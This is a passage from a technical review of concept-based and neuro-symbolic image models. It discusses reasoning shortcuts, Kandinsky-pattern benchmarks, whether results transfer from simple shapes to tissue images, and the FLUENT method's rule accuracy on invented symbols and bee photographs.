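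Galván-López and colleagues conclude that the prototypes and the search are both necessary. But when they removed the step that tries small changes, the F1 score for Sudoku boards fell only from 88.5% to 87.3%. Keeping many candidate descriptions mattered much more, since the score dropped to 2.7% with a single candidate.

### When the model learns the rule too

So far the researchers have supplied the rule. If a model learns its concepts and rule together, the concepts start without names, and a person has to work out afterwards what each one means. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a more lenient standard. A model has the intended semantics if each of its concepts matches one true concept, even if the names or order differ, and its rule reverses those differences before calculating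 the label. For example, a model may use the value 2 for red as long as its rule uses 2 wherever the intended rule uses red.

By this standard, all 72 relabellings in Kand-Logic are acceptable, because each one leaves the rule about repetition unchanged. The wrong explanations come from attaching the names "red" and "square" to the outputs before training. A researcher who named the outputs after training, by comparing them with a few labelled objects, would get the right explanation from any of the 72 models.

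In what the 2025 paper calls a joint reasoning shortcut, the concepts, the rule, or both are wrong in a way that renaming can't repair. In its main example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data includes even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. A model can merge the ten digits into two concepts, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and learn to subtract the second value from the first instead of adding them. This gives the correct results for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is wrong. In their experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues observed that learned rules were often much simpler than the intended ones.

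They also prove that, under certain conditions, joint shortcuts are impossible, so the data determine both the concepts and the rule. But there can be exponentially many shortcuts, and in their experiments existing models often failed to meet the conditions, even with several remedies combined. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, also reports that concept labels and additional tasks help but don't eliminate every joint shortcut.

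The digit example shows why concept labels may not be enough. Even if the model recognised all ten digits perfectly, it could still learn to subtract 1 for an odd second digit instead of adding it, because both rules fit all the training pairs. To rule out subtraction, the training set would have to include pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one.

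## Do results on simple shapes carry over to real images?

Most tests so far have used coloured shapes, digits or rendered solids, but people mainly need explanations of networks that classify photographs, scans or tissue samples. Results on simple shapes carry over to such images only in part. A method that fails because it can't express a rule will fail wherever that kind of rule matters. Successes carry over much less reliably, as do failures to recognise objects.

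### A simplified picture of tissue

In their 2023 review of tests for concept learning, Holzinger and colleagues write that the work of pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, inspired Kandinsky patterns and that the goal was to transfer the results to medicine. A tissue image contains many small objects of a few kinds, and a pathologist looks at their number, appearance and arrangement. For example, "immune cells surround the gland" has the same form as "small circles surround a big square".

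In the 2021 text, Holzinger and colleagues want to move from shapes back to tissue, starting with a formal language for the concepts that matter in a diagnosis. This language has to match how doctors express their understanding. They also suggest extending the patterns to real medical images. They defend the plain figures by arguing that simple images keep the training set small.

Another argument for starting with shapes is that there is little reason to trust a method on tissue if it fails on figures where everything is known. This holds for some failures, such as gammaILP's on the two-pairs rule. gammaILP doesn't record how many objects of each kind a figure contains, so it would be useless for a diagnosis that depends on the number of dividing cells, however sharp the image. The argument is weaker when a network fails to recognise what is in the figure. For example, ResNet-50 is a standard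 network for classifying photographs, yet it scored little better than chance on Shindo and colleagues' six patterns.

By 2023, Holzinger and colleagues described generalisation to real-world data as the ultimate goal of such tests. They doubted that a test should be free of bias, since real data never are, and were willing to tolerate some biases. They wanted researchers to decide in advance how far it is acceptable for a network to reach the right answers by an unintended route. They added that researchers still needed better tests of whether rule-based explanations are faithful and whether people's concepts match those inside the network.

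Their review also contains some discouraging evidence about transfer. Researchers applied a neuro-symbolic model designed for CLEVR to scenes from the video game Minecraft, but the model can't generalise to natural scenes that weren't in its training data. Most models' performance on CATER, a collection of artificial videos, didn't match their performance on real videos.

### Easy objects and supplied concepts

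The most obvious objection to Kandinsky figures is that their objects are too easy to find. Unlike the shapes in these figures, cells in tissue crowd together, overlap and get cut off at the edge of the image. The table shows how some methods from earlier sections obtained their objects and concepts.

| Test | Source of the objects | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rabold and colleagues, rearranged faces | Detectors trained on marked pixels | A list chosen by the researchers |
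| Shindo and colleagues, six Kandinsky patterns | A detector trained on 15,000 labelled figures | The same labels |
| Finzel and colleagues, symmetry | A graph supplied for each figure | The same graph |
| BEARS, three-figure task | Objects cut out by the researchers | Labels for whole examples and for some objects |
| gammaILP, two pairs | Every area that isn't grey | Clusters of similar objects, named by a language model |

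None of these tests measured whether a method can separate objects that touch or overlap. gammaILP's approach would break down on any textured background.

Supporters of simple figures can reply that clean objects let researchers test reasoning separately from recognition. If a method draws the wrong conclusion from a perfect list of objects, better recognition won't correct the error. I find this reply convincing for failures, but a method that succeeds on a perfect list still hasn't been tested on recognizing the objects.

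The concepts a network needs are also much less obvious for tissue images than for Kandinsky figures, where anyone would think of "red" and "circle". Experts can supply a vocabulary, as assumed in the 2021 plan, but someone still has to label images for each concept.

### Exact rules and familiar generators

Label rules for Kandinsky patterns are also exact and usually short, while a diagnosis may rest on several signs, none of which is always present. Researchers can make the rules less certain and still use artificial images. CURI, a data set that Holzinger and colleagues discuss, does this by generating images that several concepts could have produced, each with its own probability. The learner sees only a limited number of examples, and researchers compare it with an ideal learner that knows all the possible rules and weighs them by probability.

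The two-pairs rule illustrates this weighing. The label rule covers 54 combinations and the broad hypothesis covers 108. Suppose both are equally probable at first, and somebody draws positive examples evenly from the true pattern. Each example that fits both rules is twice as probable under the label rule, because that rule covers half as many combinations. After five such examples, the odds are 32 to 1 (2⁵ to 1) in favour of the label rule. A test could check whether a method's confidence follows these odds, as well as whether the rule it ranks highest is correct. In 2021, Holzinger and colleagues wrote that developing Kandinsky patterns further would require a grammar for ambiguous concepts.

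The last objection is that designers can tune a method to the program that makes the images, for example by cutting out everything that isn't grey. A method may also exploit less visible regularities without anyone intending it. Holzinger and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic models did not generalise well to CLOSURE, a successor to CLEVR that uses similar images but combines familiar parts of questions in new ways.

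But researchers can also use a generator to measure this tuning, by changing one setting and seeing how far the accuracy falls. Super-CLEVR, another successor, varies four things separately: how complex the objects look, how much unnecessary detail the questions contain, how common each concept is, and which properties occur together. Researchers report the fall as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a drop from 90% to 72% counts as 20%. A method that loses little accuracy under all four changes is probably not relying on quirks of one generator, although all the images are still artificial.

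### One method on invented symbols and on bees

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, tested a method called FLUENT on both artificial images and photographs, with a list of rules for each. Experts write the rules in advance, so FLUENT only has to choose the one that best fits each image, not find a rule itself. CoReX had already been tested on both kinds of image, but only its artificial task had a known label rule.

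It starts with a backbone, a network that somebody has already trained on a large collection of images. Mirhaji and colleagues train a classifier on the backbone's internal codes and, separately, a simple detector for each concept. They then estimate how often the classifier and the detectors make mistakes. The score of a rule r is

P(network's label | class of r) × Σ Π P(detector's output | true state) × P(true state)

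The product covers every concept in the rule, and the sum covers every combination of true states that satisfies the rule. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score.

An example with invented error rates shows how the parts interact. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "bumble bee", while the detectors report a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. The rule for bumble bees requires a fuzzy body without dense leg hair, and the rule for hairy leg bees requires both. Assume that the classifier outputs "bumble bee" for 95% of bumble bees and 4% of hairy leg bees, that a third of all bees have dense leg hair, and that the detector for it is right 95% of the time. The factor for the fuzzy body is the same in both scores, so we can leave it out:

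bumble bee: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.032

hairy leg bee: 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.013

FLUENT selects the bumble bee rule and rejects the detector's output. If the detector were right 99% of the time, the scores would be 0.006 and 0.013, and FLUENT would select the hairy leg rule, even though the classifier's label would still be "bumble bee". Overestimating a detector's reliability can therefore change the explanation.

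The artificial images, which are not Kandinsky patterns, contain 16 kinds of invented symbol with names like Alorn and Krad, placed at random on a tiled background. Each of the three classes has two rules, and each rule covers eight symbols. One rule, for example, requires Alorn or Vornex, requires Krad or Zandool, and excludes four other symbols. The rules depend only on which symbols are present, so the test involves no counting, positions or comparisons between objects.

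The bee photographs show six species in three groups. Each group has one rule, made from four concepts: a fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs, pollen on the hind legs, and a green head and thorax. Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 backbones on 300 artificial images and 600 photographs. The table gives results for six of the backbones, where "Rules" is the share of images for which FLUENT selected the intended rule.

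| Backbone | Artificial: labels | Artificial: concepts | Artificial: rules | Bees: labels | Bees: concepts | Bees: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B (larger training set) | 99.0% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 96.4% | 85.8% |
| Vision transformer (SigLIP 2) | 99.0% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 58.5% |
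| ConvNeXt V2, not fine-tuned | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 (torchvision) | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 85.5% | 87.8% |

### What rule accuracy measured on the artificial images

The two versions of ConvNeXt V2 both labelled more than 94% of the artificial images correctly, but their rule accuracy differed by about 40 points. The weaker version's 54.0% is not much better than guessing, since a method that identifies the right class and then picks one of that class's two rules at random will be right about half the time.

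Choosing a rule from a short list is also much easier than stating one. With the DINO backbone, the concept detectors were right 92.8% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all eight concepts in a rule would be correct for only about 55% of images. FLUENT still selected the right rule for 96.7% of images because it only had to find the best of six candidates. A method that had to write the rule itself could not use a list of candidates to make up for detector errors.

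The number of concept labels had a large effect on rule accuracy. When Mirhaji and colleagues increased the number of positive training examples per concept from 100 to 500, with equally many negative ones, accuracy rose for all 12 backbones. For ResNet-50, it rose from 35.3% to 69.7%. The explanations improved because the concept detectors recognised the symbols better. The classifier being explained doesn't use these detectors, so it hadn't changed.

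ResNet-50 also shows that a correct rule can be an unfaithful explanation. Its classifier was right on 39.0% of the artificial images, where guessing would give 33%, while the class implied by FLUENT's rule was right on 85.3%. Mirhaji and colleagues present this as a correction of the classifier's errors, which it is for someone who wants to identify the image. But the rule's class matched the network's label on only a third of the images, so a reader who used the rules to predict the network's output would usually be wrong.

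Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". The classifier learned three classes and never had to distinguish the two rules within a class. Even a perfect score would show only that FLUENT had picked the rule that fits each image, because the network might have learned something else.

### Why the bee results are harder to interpret

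On the bee photographs, rule accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 98.2%. With every backbone, it was 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points lower than the classifier's label accuracy. Each group of bees has only one rule, so a lookup table that gave the rule for the classifier's label would have scored higher than FLUENT with all 12 backbones.

The detectors may be the cause. Mirhaji and colleagues measured their error rates on selected pictures of each concept, but the test photographs were taken in the field, where a leg may be hidden or face away from the camera. If the detectors make more errors there, FLUENT would give their outputs too much weight and override a correct label, as in the bumble bee example. With the fine-tuned ConvNeXt V2, it selected a rule from a different class than the label on 83 of the 600 photographs, although the classifier had mislabeled only two.

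The scores don't directly measure whether the rules were true of the photographs, because every bee in a group received the same list of features and nobody checked which ones were visible in each picture. A green metallic sweat bee is supposed to carry pollen on its hind legs, but a real one may have none and so satisfy none of the three rules. FLUENT can't report that no rule applies, so it picks one. If it picks the rule for green metallic sweat bees, the test counts a false statement about pollen as correct.

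All 600 test photographs were also among the images that Mirhaji and colleagues used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 of them appear to come from the same observation of a bee as a training image. The scores may therefore be higher than they would be for new bees.

### Did the ranking carry over?

We used the published scores to compare how 12 backbones rank on artificial images with how they rank on bees. The rank correlation is 0.75 for concept accuracy, 0.62 for rule accuracy and 0.41 for label accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and a value close to 0 means they are unrelated. Unrelated rankings of 12 items would give a value above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty, so the result for labels could easily be chance. Several backbones are versions of the same architecture, which makes the evidence weaker than 12 separate networks would provide.

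Results on artificial images predicted results on bees reasonably well for some backbones and poorly for others. Swin-B with the larger training set came second for rules on artificial images and first on bees. ResNet-50 came ninth on artificial images and second on bees, so anyone using the artificial test to screen out weak candidates would probably have discarded it.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of this is due to the difference between artificial and natural images, because the bee task also has fewer concepts, shorter rules and only one rule per class. On artificial images, rule accuracy correlated slightly more strongly with concept accuracy (rank correlation 0.90) than with label accuracy (0.87). On bees, it correlated more strongly with label accuracy (0.90) than with concept accuracy (0.76). This reversal may have little to do with photographs, because a correct label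 almost determines the rule when each class has only one, while choosing between two rules for the same class depends on the concepts.

### Steps between shapes and photographs

A more informative comparison would keep the label rule fixed and make the images harder one step at a time. For a Kandinsky pattern, researchers could add a textured background, then let objects touch, then let them overlap. If a method's rule accuracy fell sharply at one step, they would know which change caused it. Related data sets already have some of the features needed. QLEVR places groups of objects on several differently textured backgrounds and includes questions with complicated quantities. The first Kandinsky challenge, in which Müller and Holzinger arrange small objects into big shapes, also requires a method to recognise groups as well as single objects.

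Artificial tissue could be the last step before real tissue. *SynCLay* (2022) describes a system that generates microscope images from a cell layout chosen by the user. In a test that did not focus on explanations, four pathologists rated the realism of 30 images from 1 to 10. The generated images averaged 8.31 and the real ones 7.92. The researchers had also put some cells in unnatural places, such as immune cells inside glands, and only one or two of the pathologists identified these images.

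Researchers could use such a system to build a pattern with a rule like "an immune cell lies inside a gland". In the near misses, the cell would lie just outside the gland, and the images would otherwise look like ordinary tissue. The rule would be as exact as in a Kandinsky pattern, but a method would have to find crowded, irregular cells before it could apply the rule. Researchers would also need to check the images against the layouts, because a system built to produce realistic tissue may not put every cell exactly where the layout requires.
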